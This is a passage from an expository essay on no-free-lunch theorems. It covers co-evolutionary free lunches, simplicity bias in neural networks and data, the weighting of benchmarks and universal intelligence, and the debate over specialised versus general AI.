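Wolpert and Macready also overstate their result. They write in their introduction that some self-play algorithms are superior to others "for all problems", and in their conclusion they repeat the claim for all payoff functions. They prove only that these algorithms do better on average. Their own comparison of deep and broad search contradicts the stronger claim, because in one of their figures the deep search does at least as well on only about 62% to 74% of payoff functions, depending on the size of the game.

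The stronger claim also fails for the two champion rules in their proof, one of which picks the move with the highest expected worst payoff and the other the move with the lowest. This failure doesn't show up in the small example because the second rule never wins there. Suppose instead that payoffs can be 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and that each move has been tested once, with a result of 2/3 for move 1 and 1 for move 2. The first rule picks move 2, which has an expected worst payoff of 2/3, compared with 5/9 for move 1. If the untested reply gives 1 against move 1 and 1/3 against move 2, the first rule scores 1/3 and the supposedly inferior rule scores 2/3.

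### Weaker opponents

Few real opponents find the most damaging reply every time. Wolpert and Macready therefore consider an opponent who knows only some of the payoffs. It plays the most damaging reply it knows to the champion's move, or a random reply if it knows none. The table applies this rule to the training record from the small example.

| Share of payoffs the opponent knows | Expected payoff of move 1 | Expected payoff of move 2 |
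|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 5/8 | 7/8 |
| Half | 29/48 | 41/48 |
| Three quarters | 9/16 | 13/16 |
| All | 1/2 | 3/4 |

Both moves do better against a less knowledgeable opponent, but move 2 stays ahead by exactly 1/4.

However, the best search rule can change with how the opponent replies. In the game with ten moves and ten replies, suppose the opponent replies at random, so that a move's score is its average payoff. There is still a free lunch, but broad search now does better, scoring about 0.541 to deep search's 0.537. One very high payoff among ten raises a move's average noticeably, even though it does little for the minimum. The average payoff over all ten replies to a single move is rarely far from 1/2.

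A much larger reversal of this kind occurred in the board game Othello. *Improving Coevolution by Random Sampling* (Jaśkowski, Liskowski and colleagues, 2013) compared five ways of training simple players that evaluate a position with one weight per square. Each method ran 120 times, with a million games per run. The researchers measured the resulting players' average results against random players and ran a tournament between the methods.

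| Opponents in training | Score against random players | Score in the tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Random players only | 86.5% | 47.7% |
| A second population and random players | 86.4% | 51.3% |
| The same population and random players | 83.6% | 54.9% |
| The same population | 80.3% | 50.0% |
| A second population | 80.0% | 46.2% |

Training against random players gave the best average result but came fourth in the tournament, where every opponent was fairly strong. Jaśkowski and colleagues say that deciding which score matters more in practice requires an assumption about the opponents that players will meet. This is again an assumption about a distribution, but over opponents rather than games.

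### Evolution without a champion

In Wolpert and Macready's model of biological co-evolution, any two sets of rules for choosing strategies again perform equally well on average, provided the same combination of strategies and population sizes never recurs. Wolpert and Macready consider this a reasonable approximation. In the model, several species or genes interact, and at each step their strategies and current population sizes determine the next population sizes. Each participant's score depends only on what happened during this process, since no one picks a winner at the end to face a new opponent, so the ordinary theorem applies.

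This average covers every possible way strategies could affect population sizes, including ones in which being eaten helps a species multiply. The result therefore does not imply that real species would do equally well with any strategy, just as the original theorem does not imply that all algorithms perform equally well on real problems.

### Other ways to score a champion

Later researchers extended the result beyond worst payoffs. *Bridging Supervised Learning and Test-Based Co-optimization* (Popovici, 2017) describes a broader class of problems in which a candidate must do well on many tests, too many to run them all. For example, an engineer might want to place a few automatic valves in a network of water pipes so that the network copes with as many kinds of damage as possible. Each placement is a candidate, which corresponds to a move, and each pattern of damage is a test, which corresponds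 to a reply.

In papers from 2008 and 2009, Service and Tauritz found free lunches for other ways of combining test results. One of these looks for candidates that no other candidate beats in every respect. If one car is cheaper and another uses less fuel, neither can be better in every respect, so a search can save tests by not comparing them further. Service also showed that such free lunches do not depend on whether extra tests can make the final choice worse.

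Popovici works through an example with three candidates and two tests. Each candidate gets a penalty of 0 or 1 on each test, which gives 64 equally likely tables of results, and the aim is to choose a candidate with a low total penalty. Suppose candidate $a$ gets a penalty of 1 on its first test. Its expected total is then 1.5, while each untested candidate has an expected total of 1, so it is better to choose one of those. If there is time for one more test, running it on an untested candidate lowers the expected total of the final choice to 0.75, while running it on $a$ leaves it at 1. As before, the choice that is better on average is not better in every table. In one of the 64, $a$ gets 0 on its second test and the other two candidates get 1 on both of theirs, so $a$ has the lowest total.

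The calculation behind these figures is simple when the score is a total. If a candidate has taken $k$ of $n$ tests, and $\bar v$ is the average of the possible results, its expected total is

$$\text{(sum of the } k \text{ known results)} + (n-k)\,\bar v.$$

The second term is the same for any two candidates with equal numbers of tests remaining, so past success does not help predict performance on future tests. Popovici calls the corresponding free lunch in supervised learning "rather unsatisfying", because the entire difference between learners comes from errors on examples they have already seen. The advantage in this example also comes from tests already seen, although a co-evolutionary search can choose those tests.

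### The conservation-of-information critique

In *Conservation of Information in Coevolutionary Searches*, Ewert and Marks (2017) argue that co-evolution does not really escape the no-free-lunch theorem. Their paper appeared in *BIO-Complexity*, a journal associated with the intelligent design movement. They accept the earlier proofs and agree that some co-evolutionary algorithms beat others when performance is averaged uniformly over all problems, but they object to the conclusion that co-evolution therefore needs less prior knowledge about the problem.

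They distinguish a full query, which reveals a candidate's results on all tests, from a "subjacent" query, which reveals its result on only one. If all tables of results are equally likely, every algorithm that uses full queries performs equally well. They also prove that for any algorithm that uses subjacent queries, some algorithm that makes the same number of full queries does at least as well. Both results are correct, and the first is the symmetry between moves described above.

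But the second compares very different amounts of work. In the game with ten moves and ten replies, ten full queries reveal all 100 payoffs, and the best move then has an expected worst payoff of about 0.248. This is twice what the deep search achieves, but it takes ten times as many games.

An example from Ewert and Marks shows how much partial testing can save. An insecticide has to kill ten kinds of bug. Each candidate has a 1/2 chance of killing each kind, so about one in a thousand kills all ten. The table uses their formulas to show how likely three strategies are to end with a working insecticide after 100 single tests.

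| Strategy | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Test 100 insecticides on one kind of bug | 0.2% |
| Test 10 insecticides on all ten kinds | 1.1% |
| Drop each insecticide at its first failure | about 5% |

An insecticide first fails after two tests on average, so the third strategy tries about 50 insecticides in 100 tests. Ewert and Marks calculate that these 100 tests are worth about 51 full queries, which would take 510 tests. They nevertheless present this as a loss because 51 is less than 100.

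Other patterns of testing do better under other scores. If the aim is to find a candidate that comes first on every test, only the winner of the first test can qualify. Ewert and Marks therefore find that one test per candidate is as good as a full query. They credit Woodward and Neil with the result that if all algorithms use the same rule to stop testing a candidate, it makes no difference which candidates they try next.

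*A Comparison of Evaluation Methods in Coevolution* (Yo and de Jong, 2007) compared co-evolution with exhaustive testing on a real problem, using the same total number of tests for each method. The candidates were rules for updating a row of nine cells, each 0 or 1, to find out which value was in the majority at the start. Exhaustive testing tried every candidate on all 512 possible starting rows, while co-evolution used a set of 64 starting rows that evolved along with the candidates. All four versions of co-evolution found better rules than exhaustive testing did, especially early on. The problem was small and each method had ten runs, but the result supports counting single tests rather than full queries.

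Ewert and Marks make a stronger case about prior knowledge. They point out that a draughts program known for learning without human expertise had built-in look-ahead search and a built-in count of each side's piece advantage. In an early experiment, Hillis co-evolved networks that sort 16 numbers, but the networks started with 32 comparisons copied from the best known designs, just over half of the total. The small advantages that exist under a uniform average could not have replaced this knowledge.

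### What a structured game allows

The gains can be far larger when the game has a helpful structure. Benford and Lehre (2025), in *Why Playing Against Diverse and Challenging Opponents Speeds Up Coevolution*, study an artificial game with a series of $n$ challenges. At each one, the challenger picks one of two versions and the responder answers it. The players swap roles only if the answer is wrong, and whoever is the responder after the last challenge wins. Perfect play therefore requires the correct answer to both versions of every challenge, although each game shows only one version of each.

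Their algorithm keeps a probability for every choice in the game. It repeatedly draws two strategies from these probabilities, plays them against each other and shifts the probabilities towards the winner. A small correction stops the probabilities from settling too early. Benford and Lehre prove that, with suitable settings, the algorithm very probably finds a perfect strategy within a number of games proportional to $n^2\log^3 n$. They also prove that any evolutionary algorithm that evaluates strategies only against uniformly random opponents almost certainly needs a number of games that grows exponentially with $n$.

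The rules of the game suggest why a player learns so little from random opponents. A player who has mastered the last 30 challenges needs to become the responder only once during them, and a random opponent in that role gives it up with probability 1/2 at each challenge. The player therefore loses at most about one game in a billion, whatever happens earlier, so game results contain almost no information about how to answer the earlier challenges. Against an opponent who has also mastered the last 30, a mistake at challenge 31 from the end decides the game, because that opponent doesn't give the role up.

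### Digital Red Queen

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) tested self-play in a richer setting, the programming game Core War. Small programs called warriors share the memory of a simulated computer, where they can overwrite each other's code, and compete to make each other crash. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote the first versions of new warriors and then proposed changes to them, and an evolutionary algorithm kept the changes that worked.

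In the first experiment, the researchers took 294 warriors written by people and ran a separate search for a program to beat each one, keeping the opponent fixed. Of the human warriors, 89.1% lost to at least one evolved warrior, and 96.3% lost to or tied with at least one. But each evolved warrior beat or tied with only 27.9% of the human warriors on average. Most had specialised in exploiting one opponent.

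The second experiment used self-play over many rounds. Each new warrior had to defeat its predecessors, either all of them or only the most recent few. The researchers did this from 96 starting warriors and tested the champion of each round against 317 human warriors. On average, champions from later rounds beat or tied with a larger share of the human warriors. One of the best beat 80.1% of them and tied with a further 4.4%. Champions from different starting points also came to behave more alike, although their code remained as varied as before. This convergence was weak and visible only when Kumar and colleagues combined many runs.

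The average rose even when each warrior trained only against the previous champion, so improvement did not require a long memory. A longer memory did reduce cycles, in which one warrior beats a second, the second beats a third and the third beats the first. With a history of ten rounds instead of one, the number of cycles fell by 77%. Cycles make it harder to select a champion, because a warrior can beat the latest champion and still lose to an older one.

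These experiments measured performance in one game against a particular collection of human programs, not a uniform average over games or a worst payoff. Most of the human warriors would do very poorly on Wolpert and Macready's worst-payoff score, because the first experiment found a winning opponent for nearly nine in ten of them. An evolved warrior that wins 80% of its matches could get the same score, since a single program that beats it would be enough.

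## Whether real data and neural networks share a bias towards simplicity

The theorems show which problem distributions allow a free lunch, but we need data to learn what real problems are like. Goldblum and colleagues argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real data are mostly simple and that neural networks favour simple functions, so one kind of learner can do well on many problems. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to reduce errors on the training data, usually by stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small batch of examples.

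### How far real datasets compress

Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, but any compressed file gives an upper limit if the size of the decompression program is included. Goldblum and colleagues compressed two standard datasets with an ordinary program, bzip2. Counting the decompression program, a collection of Amazon reviews shrank to 393 MB and a collection of recorded speech to 8.36 GB. If the reviews were drawn uniformly from all files of their length, the chance of compressing them this far would be less than one in $10^{1{,}292{,}913{,}987}$.

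Part of this compression is possible only because text uses some characters more often than others. To measure the rest, the researchers shuffled the data at random, which preserves how often each symbol occurs. The shuffled reviews took 837 MB, more than twice as much as the originals. This is a test of block uniformity if we treat each position in the file as an input and the symbol there as its value. Under a block-uniform distribution, the original order would be no more likely than any other, and almost no order compresses to half the usual size. Shuffling made much less difference to the speech, which then took 9.69 GB, but bzip2 relies on repeated strings of bytes, which are rare in recorded sound.

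Supervised learning depends on patterns in the labels, and a trained network can be used to compress those labels. If the network gives the correct label a probability of $p$, arithmetic coding can store that label in about $-\log_2 p$ bits. The total must also include the network and the decoding program. For example, the labels of 50,000 images in ten equally common classes take about 166,000 bits. A network with an average log loss of one bit per label reduces this to 50,000, so the labels are compressible if the network and program together take less than 116,000 bits.

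To keep the networks small, Goldblum and colleagues let training change the weights only along a few hundred to a few thousand random directions, then rounded the results. The program took about 20,000 bits. They compressed the labels of most of the tables they tried, and of two collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Random labels can almost never be compressed like this. The researchers prove that any classifier with a description much shorter than the list of random labels will almost certainly do little better than chance, even on the data used to train it.

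People mostly collect and publish data in which they expect to find a pattern. So although the results show that published datasets are far from uniform draws, they are weaker evidence about problems nobody has thought worth publishing.

### One network for different kinds of data

A convolutional network looks for the same small patterns in every part of an image, which suits photographs. Goldblum and colleagues gave such a network tables instead, on subjects such as flight delays and clicks on advertisements. They turned each row into an image with one pixel per feature, so neighbouring pixels had no special relationship. The network still predicted well. To explain this, the researchers used a bound that holds with probability $1-\delta$:

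$$\text{error on new cases} \;\le\; \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{K\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $K$ is the length of the compressed network in bits and $n$ is the number of training examples. With a million examples and a network of 20,000 bits, the gap is at most 8.3 percentage points with 99% probability. On the tables, such bounds came close to the errors that the researchers measured. A method designed for tables might still do better, since the bound limits only this network's error.

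A learner can favour simple functions without excluding complicated ones. In another experiment, Goldblum and colleagues averaged the outputs of a small image network, GoogLeNet, and a much larger one, ViT-B/16, adding a penalty for relying on the larger one. The table gives the percentage of test images that each classified correctly.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
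| GoogLeNet | 93.8 | 75.2 | 69.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 72.0 | 48.1 | 81.1 |
| Combination | 93.9 | 72.0 | 81.1 |

The small network did better on the two smaller datasets, and the large one did better on ImageNet. The combination matched the better network on two of the datasets and came within about three points of it on the third.

### The sequences that language models favour

A language model gives a probability to each possible next piece of text, so researchers can measure directly which sequences it favours. Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from formulas that combine the number 2 and the position $i$ by addition, multiplication and integer division. The formula $(2+i)\times i$, for example, gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They defined a sequence's complexity as the size of the smallest formula that produces it. The probability GPT-3 gave a sequence fell roughly exponentially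 with the sequence's complexity, much as it does under a universal prior. The largest version of GPT-3 gave simple sequences higher probabilities than much smaller versions did.

GPT-3 had learned from human writing, which contains many simple sequences. The researchers therefore also tested untrained GPT-2 models with random weights. They used these models to generate a million sequences of ten binary symbols, and measured each sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated. Simple sequences were again exponentially more likely than complicated ones.

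But the effect on average complexity was small. For sequences of 100 symbols, uniform random choice gave an average complexity of 98.36 and the untrained models gave about 98.00. This difference is statistically clear only because each average covers 100,000 sequences. Training on text reduced the average to between 46 and 61, depending on model size, so most of the preference for repetition in this test came from training.

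### Random networks and Boolean functions

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, studied target functions that take seven binary inputs and return 0 or 1, a case small enough to examine in detail. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so each function can be written as a string of 128 bits, and there are about $3\times10^{38}$ such functions. The researchers chose the weights of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. They measured each function's complexity with a Lempel–Ziv method, which compresses a string by finding repeated pieces.

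They found that the probability of a function $f$ with complexity $K(f)$ was roughly proportional to $2^{-K(f)}$. The number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$, so the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to have any complexity. If the bias were slightly weaker, with probability proportional to $2^{-0.8K}$, functions with a complexity of 120 would together be about a million times as likely as functions with a complexity of 20.

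The researchers weakened the bias by drawing the initial weights from a wider range. The simplest functions were then still about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function, but the network usually produced complicated functions because there are so many of them. They trained both versions of the network on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. On simple targets, the version with the weaker bias made significantly more errors. A learner that chose at random among the $2^{64}$ functions that fit the training data did no better than chance.

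Both networks did badly on very complicated targets, and all three learners perform equally well when averaged over all targets, as the no-free-lunch theorem requires. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) had already said that a bias towards simplicity probably makes predictions worse on more random data. Mingard and colleagues found a similar pattern on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digit images, and on CIFAR-10. Networks with a wider range of initial weights made more errors, and their disadvantage shrank when the researchers mislabelled some of the digits.

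### Whether the bias comes from the weights or from training

Mingard and colleagues could largely predict the complexity of the functions that training finds without using information about the training method. They multiplied the probability that a random network has a given complexity by the probability that a function of that complexity fits the training data. For example, a function that is wrong on 10% of inputs fits 64 random examples only about 0.1% of the time.

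This supports the volume hypothesis, which is that most settings of the weights that fit the training data generalise well, so training only has to find a typical one. The alternative is that training finds settings that generalise unusually well. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022) describes evidence that networks learn simple functions early in training and more complicated ones later, which could itself produce a bias towards simplicity.

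Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, proved a version of the volume hypothesis. Their learner chooses weights at random until the network fits all the training data. Suppose a random network computes the true function with probability $p$. The learner's error is then below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the number of examples exceeds

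$$\frac{-\ln p + 3\ln(2/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

The learner needs about $1/p$ guesses on average to reach the true function, so it effectively chooses from a class of about that many functions. As with the universal prior, the penalty for a function is the negative logarithm of its prior probability.

This probability can be surprisingly high in a large network, because many different settings of the weights compute the same function. Suppose a network has 100 inputs, 1,000 hidden units (the units between the inputs and the output) and one output. It has 101,000 weights, each with 16 possible values including zero. Suppose also that five hidden units are enough to compute the true function. The large network can copy those five units and set the outgoing weights of its other 995 to zero. The 99,500 weights leading into the 995 units can then have any values, so only 1,500 weights need particular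 values. For an error below 5% with 99% probability, the bound requires about 83,500 examples. It would require more than five million if all 101,000 weights needed particular values.

The theorem makes an assumption about the problem, that a narrow network can compute the true function. It also covers random guessing rather than gradient descent, and experiments comparing the two have given conflicting results. Chiang and colleagues found in small experiments that random guessing generalised as well as gradient descent. Peleg and Hein, using at most 32 training examples, found that random guessing did worse. Yang and colleagues, who used much more data, again found support for the volume hypothesis.

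Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement. Guessing weights at random would almost never find a network that fits hundreds of examples, so they used a method from physics that moves randomly through the possible weights and avoids combinations of training and test accuracy it has visited often. This let them estimate how many settings of the weights give each combination. Their networks had between 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each either $+1$ or $-1$. The table shows test accuracy for the smallest network on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothing. Chance is 10% on both.

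| Dataset and number of training examples | Typical network that fits the data | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% |
| MNIST, 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% |
| MNIST, 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient descent generally shrinks as the dataset grows. This is true of most of their comparisons when the advantage is measured in percentage points. Measured as a ratio of errors, however, the advantage grows on MNIST. The typical network makes 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 examples, and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST the ratio falls from 1.7 to 1.4. Both explanations therefore have some support, because typical networks that fit the data do far better than chance, and gradient descent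 finds better ones. The experiments do not show how this would change with millions of examples, or with weights that can take many values.

### When the simplest pattern is misleading

A bias towards simplicity can also be too strong. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes artificial datasets with several features, one of which is simpler to use than the others. Trained networks relied only on the simplest feature. When the researchers randomised that feature, these networks did no better than chance. When they instead removed it before training, the networks learned the more complicated features and reached 100% accuracy.

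A network might learn to recognise ships by the water around them and fail on a ship in dry dock. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a problem that has resisted solution for decades is unlikely to have a trivial solution, so a very simple rule that seems to work is suspect. One of its proposals is to use a small network to detect such shortcuts in a dataset. This prior is a preference against very simple functions, which is reasonable if the problem is known to be hard.

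### Simple in which language

These experiments measure simplicity by the size of a file, formula or compressed network, or by the length of a repeated block. Each measure depends on a description language.

The choice of language makes little difference to the claim that real data are not uniform. A program that translates between two languages might take a few megabytes, whereas the original reviews took 444 MB less than the shuffled ones. But a translating program could easily be longer than the 128 bits needed to specify one of Mingard and colleagues' Boolean functions, so the choice of language could completely change which of those functions count as simple. Mingard and colleagues report similar results with other standard measures of complexity, which makes it less likely that the result depends on the Lempel–Ziv method but does not justify preferring those measures to others.

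Ebtekar and colleagues do not dispute Goldblum and colleagues' findings, but they ask what real data are simple relative to, and why we should expect them to stay simple. If the answer is that simple functions have worked well so far, the no-free-lunch count for past problems applies again. Goldblum and colleagues concede that no mathematical proof can establish what real datasets are like. Their experiments help explain why networks have succeeded on existing data, but expecting the same success on future data requires an assumption that does not follow from the experiments.

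### Networks as approximations to universal prediction

A network that favours simple functions need not approximate the universal prior, which gives substantial weight to every short program. A Lempel–Ziv compressor would find no pattern in the output of a good random-number generator, even if the generator's code is short. Mingard and colleagues' result therefore shows a preference for repetitive functions, which are only some of the functions a universal prior would favour. In an earlier version of the paper, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), they wrote that much more work was needed to find out whether the connection with Solomonoff's theory is superficial or profound.

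Limited computing time is another difference. Goldblum and colleagues point out that a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, does a bounded amount of computation for each input, so it cannot run many algorithms that are short to write but need more steps. Buzaglo and colleagues' theorem shows a bias towards narrow networks. Ebtekar and colleagues note that these are related to short programs but not the same, and consider it an open question whether the bias extends to all short programs.

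Researchers have also tried to train networks to predict as Solomonoff's theory prescribes. In 2023, Delétang and colleagues drew attention to the link between prediction and compression in *Language Modeling Is Compression*. In 2024, Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on the output of random programs run with a time limit. The networks learned to predict this output and could also predict sequences from other kinds of algorithm. In 2025, Bloem trained networks on the results of repeated random computations. He found that they could predict some real data without having trained on any, and that larger networks predicted it better.

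Ebtekar and colleagues add that the training data cannot fully explain such results. By the no-free-lunch counting argument, even training sequences drawn from a universal prior do not determine the predictions for new sequences, so a network that predicts new sequences well must have a suitable bias of its own.

In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) adapt the choice of programs to the learner. A generator network writes short programs in a very simple language that can express any computation, and a learner network practises predicting their output one byte at a time. The generator gets a reward when training on an output would move the learner's weights along the same line as their recent overall movement. Cowsik and colleagues expect useful patterns to produce such consistent changes, and noise not to. Rewarding unpredictable output instead would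 encourage the generator to produce noise.

They then tested the learner on real data that it had never trained on. They fitted the loss by

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-b},$$

where $C$ is the amount of computation used in training and $E$ is the lowest loss that the curve approaches. If $b$ is 0.123, ten times as much computation removes about 25% of the loss above $E$. The table compares their values of $b$ with published values for models trained directly on the same kind of data.

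| Kind of data | Self-play | Direct training |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 0.123 | 0.048–0.099 |
| Small photographs | 0.066–0.145 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Audio | 0.141–0.260 | 0.12–0.14 |
| Formal mathematics | 0.129 | 0.17 |
| Program code | 0.113–0.116 | 0.17 |
| DNA | 0.435 | 0.01–0.06 |

The values describe how fast the loss falls towards $E$, so similar values for most kinds of data do not mean that a model trained by self-play predicts as well as one trained directly on the data. Cowsik and colleagues expect $E$ to be higher without real data, because self-play cannot teach a model facts about the world. The DNA result may partly reflect how easily a model can learn that the data use only eight of the 256 possible byte values, which reduces the loss from eight bits per symbol to three.

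Self-play also reduced the amount of real data needed in later training. A network that began with the self-play weights needed 421 million bytes of photographs to finish training, compared with 588 million for one that began with random weights. The two networks' losses were much closer at the end of training than at the start. These counts don't include the self-play itself.

Cowsik and colleagues also trained a learner on programs drawn from a fixed universal prior, using the same language. Its loss on real data fell much more slowly than the self-play learner's. Among 164 million programs from the fixed prior, the researchers found none that produced a Fibonacci-like sequence, while the self-play generator had produced one by round 512. The fixed prior would be the natural choice for imitating Solomonoff's predictor if computation were unlimited, but with limited computation the learner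 did better on real data when its training programs moved away from that prior.

Training on sequences from artificial grammars worked better than self-play for text and code, but worse for images, music and sound. The researchers used the loss on web text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate, so real data had some indirect influence on the self-play results. All their models had fewer than 25 million weights, and they have not tested whether the trends continue in larger ones.

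## What benchmark results show about AI methods

A benchmark consists of test problems, a weight for each problem and a rule for scoring results. In the terms of the no-free-lunch theorems, it is a problem distribution and a performance measure. The method with the highest average score has a free lunch under that distribution and measure, but a different method may have the highest average if the weights change.

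### How reweighting reverses a ranking

Suppose method A scores 90 on one type of problem and 40 on another, while method B scores 60 and 70. If a share $w$ of the problems are of the first type, A's average is $90w+40(1-w)$ and B's is $60w+70(1-w)$, so A leads by

$$60w-30$$

points. When 40% of the problems are of the first type, B wins by 66 to 60. At 50% both methods average 65, and at 60% A wins by 70 to 64. The order flips when the first type's share passes one half, although neither method has changed.

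Many benchmarks count every problem equally. Van Stein, Kononova and Bäck (2025) point out in *From Performance to Understanding* that comparisons of optimisation algorithms typically assume a uniform distribution too. The distribution is uniform over the benchmark's problems, not over all possible target functions, so methods can differ in average performance. The benchmark's designers set the weight of each problem type by deciding how many problems of that type to include.

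If the test problems are a large random sample from some source, a clear win is good evidence that the method would also win on further problems from that source. To expect a win on other tasks, we need the extra premise that their distribution is similar enough, and the size of the lead determines how similar. If neither method ever leads by more than $D$ points on a type of problem, then moving from the distribution $P$ to $Q$ changes the average lead by at most

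$$D\sum_i |P(i)-Q(i)|,$$

where $i$ runs over the types. In the example, $D$ is 30. If the first type's share falls from 60% to 55%, the sum is 0.1 and the lead changes by at most 3 points, so A's lead of 6 survives. If the share falls to 50%, the lead can disappear, and here it does.

A method that scores best on every problem type in a benchmark also scores best overall, however those types are weighted. This result doesn't cover types missing from the benchmark. A long record of benchmark wins that carried over to new tasks would make the premise more plausible, but the no-free-lunch count for past problems also applies to that record.

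### Weighting environments by simplicity

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a general rule for setting the weights in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment here is a program that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. If $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that an agent with policy $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$, on a scale from 0 to 1, the agent's intelligence is

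$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_\mu 2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi.$$

The sum covers all computable environments, and $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of environment $\mu$. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. An improvement in one environment of complexity 10 bits therefore counts as much as the same improvement in 1,024 environments of complexity 20 bits.

This measure is a benchmark with a universal prior as its problem distribution. AIXI, the theoretical agent discussed earlier, has the highest possible score by definition, provided the same reference machine defines both the agent and the measure.

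A different machine can reverse the ranking. Suppose AIXI, defined with an ordinary machine, starts by pressing a red button. Suppose also that an environment gives full reward as long as the agent presses only the blue button, and no reward from the moment it does anything else. We can build a universal machine that first reads ten bits of its program. If all ten are 0, it runs the rest as the ordinary machine would. Otherwise, it runs the blue-button environment.

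If coin tosses generate the program, the blue-button environment has a probability of at least 1,023/1,024. An agent that only presses the blue button then scores above 0.999, and AIXI scores below 0.001. Leike and Hutter prove more generally that, for any computable policy, there is a machine on which it scores as close to the maximum as we like, and that there are also machines on which AIXI scores as close to the minimum as we like. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

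In prediction, enough data makes up for a badly chosen machine, but here the weights never change.

The blue-button machine is contrived, and machines that people would choose may give similar results for most agents, but the measure itself provides no reason to prefer them. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for how the environments are weighted.

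The universal intelligence measure is also hard to turn into a practical test because it is computable only in the limit, as Legg and Veness (2011) note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. Any practical version has to fix a reference machine, which determines the weight each environment receives.

### The case for specialised systems

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, use the no-free-lunch theorem to argue against artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a goal in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). People define AGI in many ways, often as an AI that can do everything a person can. Goldfeder and colleagues think that definitions based on human abilities are not really general, because people are specialists too. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but writing a program that beats him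 is not particularly difficult.

They consider definitions that cover every computable task infeasible, since no algorithm is best on every problem. They also argue that a system that divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. Their main practical example is AlphaFold, which greatly improved protein structure prediction using a design and training data specific to that task. They expect a system that has to fold both proteins and laundry to do worse on proteins than a specialist, unless it contains specialised parts.

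The theorem supports only part of this. It rules out a method that is best on every problem, but specialists have no advantage over generalists under it, because all methods perform equally well when averaged uniformly over all problems. It also doesn't imply that different tasks need different systems. Tasks involving proteins and laundry can together form one problem distribution, and a system that can tell the two apart could in principle do as well as two specialists. Whether it does depends on its capacity and on how the tasks interact in training. Goldfeder and colleagues cite evidence that training on several tasks helps when they share structure and can hurt performance when they compete.

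The argument about resources assumes that all tasks deserve equal effort. If the first task has a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, the first ten carry 99.9% of the total, so a system that ignored all the others could still score very well. Legg and Hutter's measure is a weighted average, so a high score doesn't require strong performance in every computable environment. Goldfeder and colleagues list the measure as infeasible because no system with finite resources can perform strongly in all of them.

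McDermott objected to the advice that algorithms must specialise in a "domain", a word that people who give this advice rarely define. He thinks existing general-purpose algorithms may already suit real problems.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" in place of AGI. Such a system can learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new tasks, and they criticise tests of fixed skills because the list of possible skills is endless. But averaging learning speed also requires a list of tasks. If all target functions count equally, no learner improves on unseen inputs on average, so none learns faster than another. Restricting the list to useful tasks avoids this problem, but Goldfeder and colleagues leave open what counts as useful, and this determines how much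 weight each task gets.

### The reply from defenders of general systems

LeCun had made a similar case on a podcast in 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied publicly that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, according to The Decoder's report *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent in the distribution it is learning. But he argued that a general system's architecture can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that brains and large AI models are approximately such systems.

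Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems because their time, memory and attention are limited. They add that people feel their intelligence is general because they cannot see their own blind spots.

Being able to learn anything with enough data is also a very weak property. A lookup table can learn any function with finitely many inputs by storing every example, but it is useless on inputs it has not seen. Ebtekar and colleagues similarly note that people often explain neural networks' success by their ability to approximate any function, but histograms can do that too.

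Hassabis argues more convincingly from the range of things people have learned to do. Evolution shaped human brains for hunting and gathering, yet people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747. If brains shaped for one set of tasks also succeeded at such different ones, the tasks must share some structure that a single learner can use.

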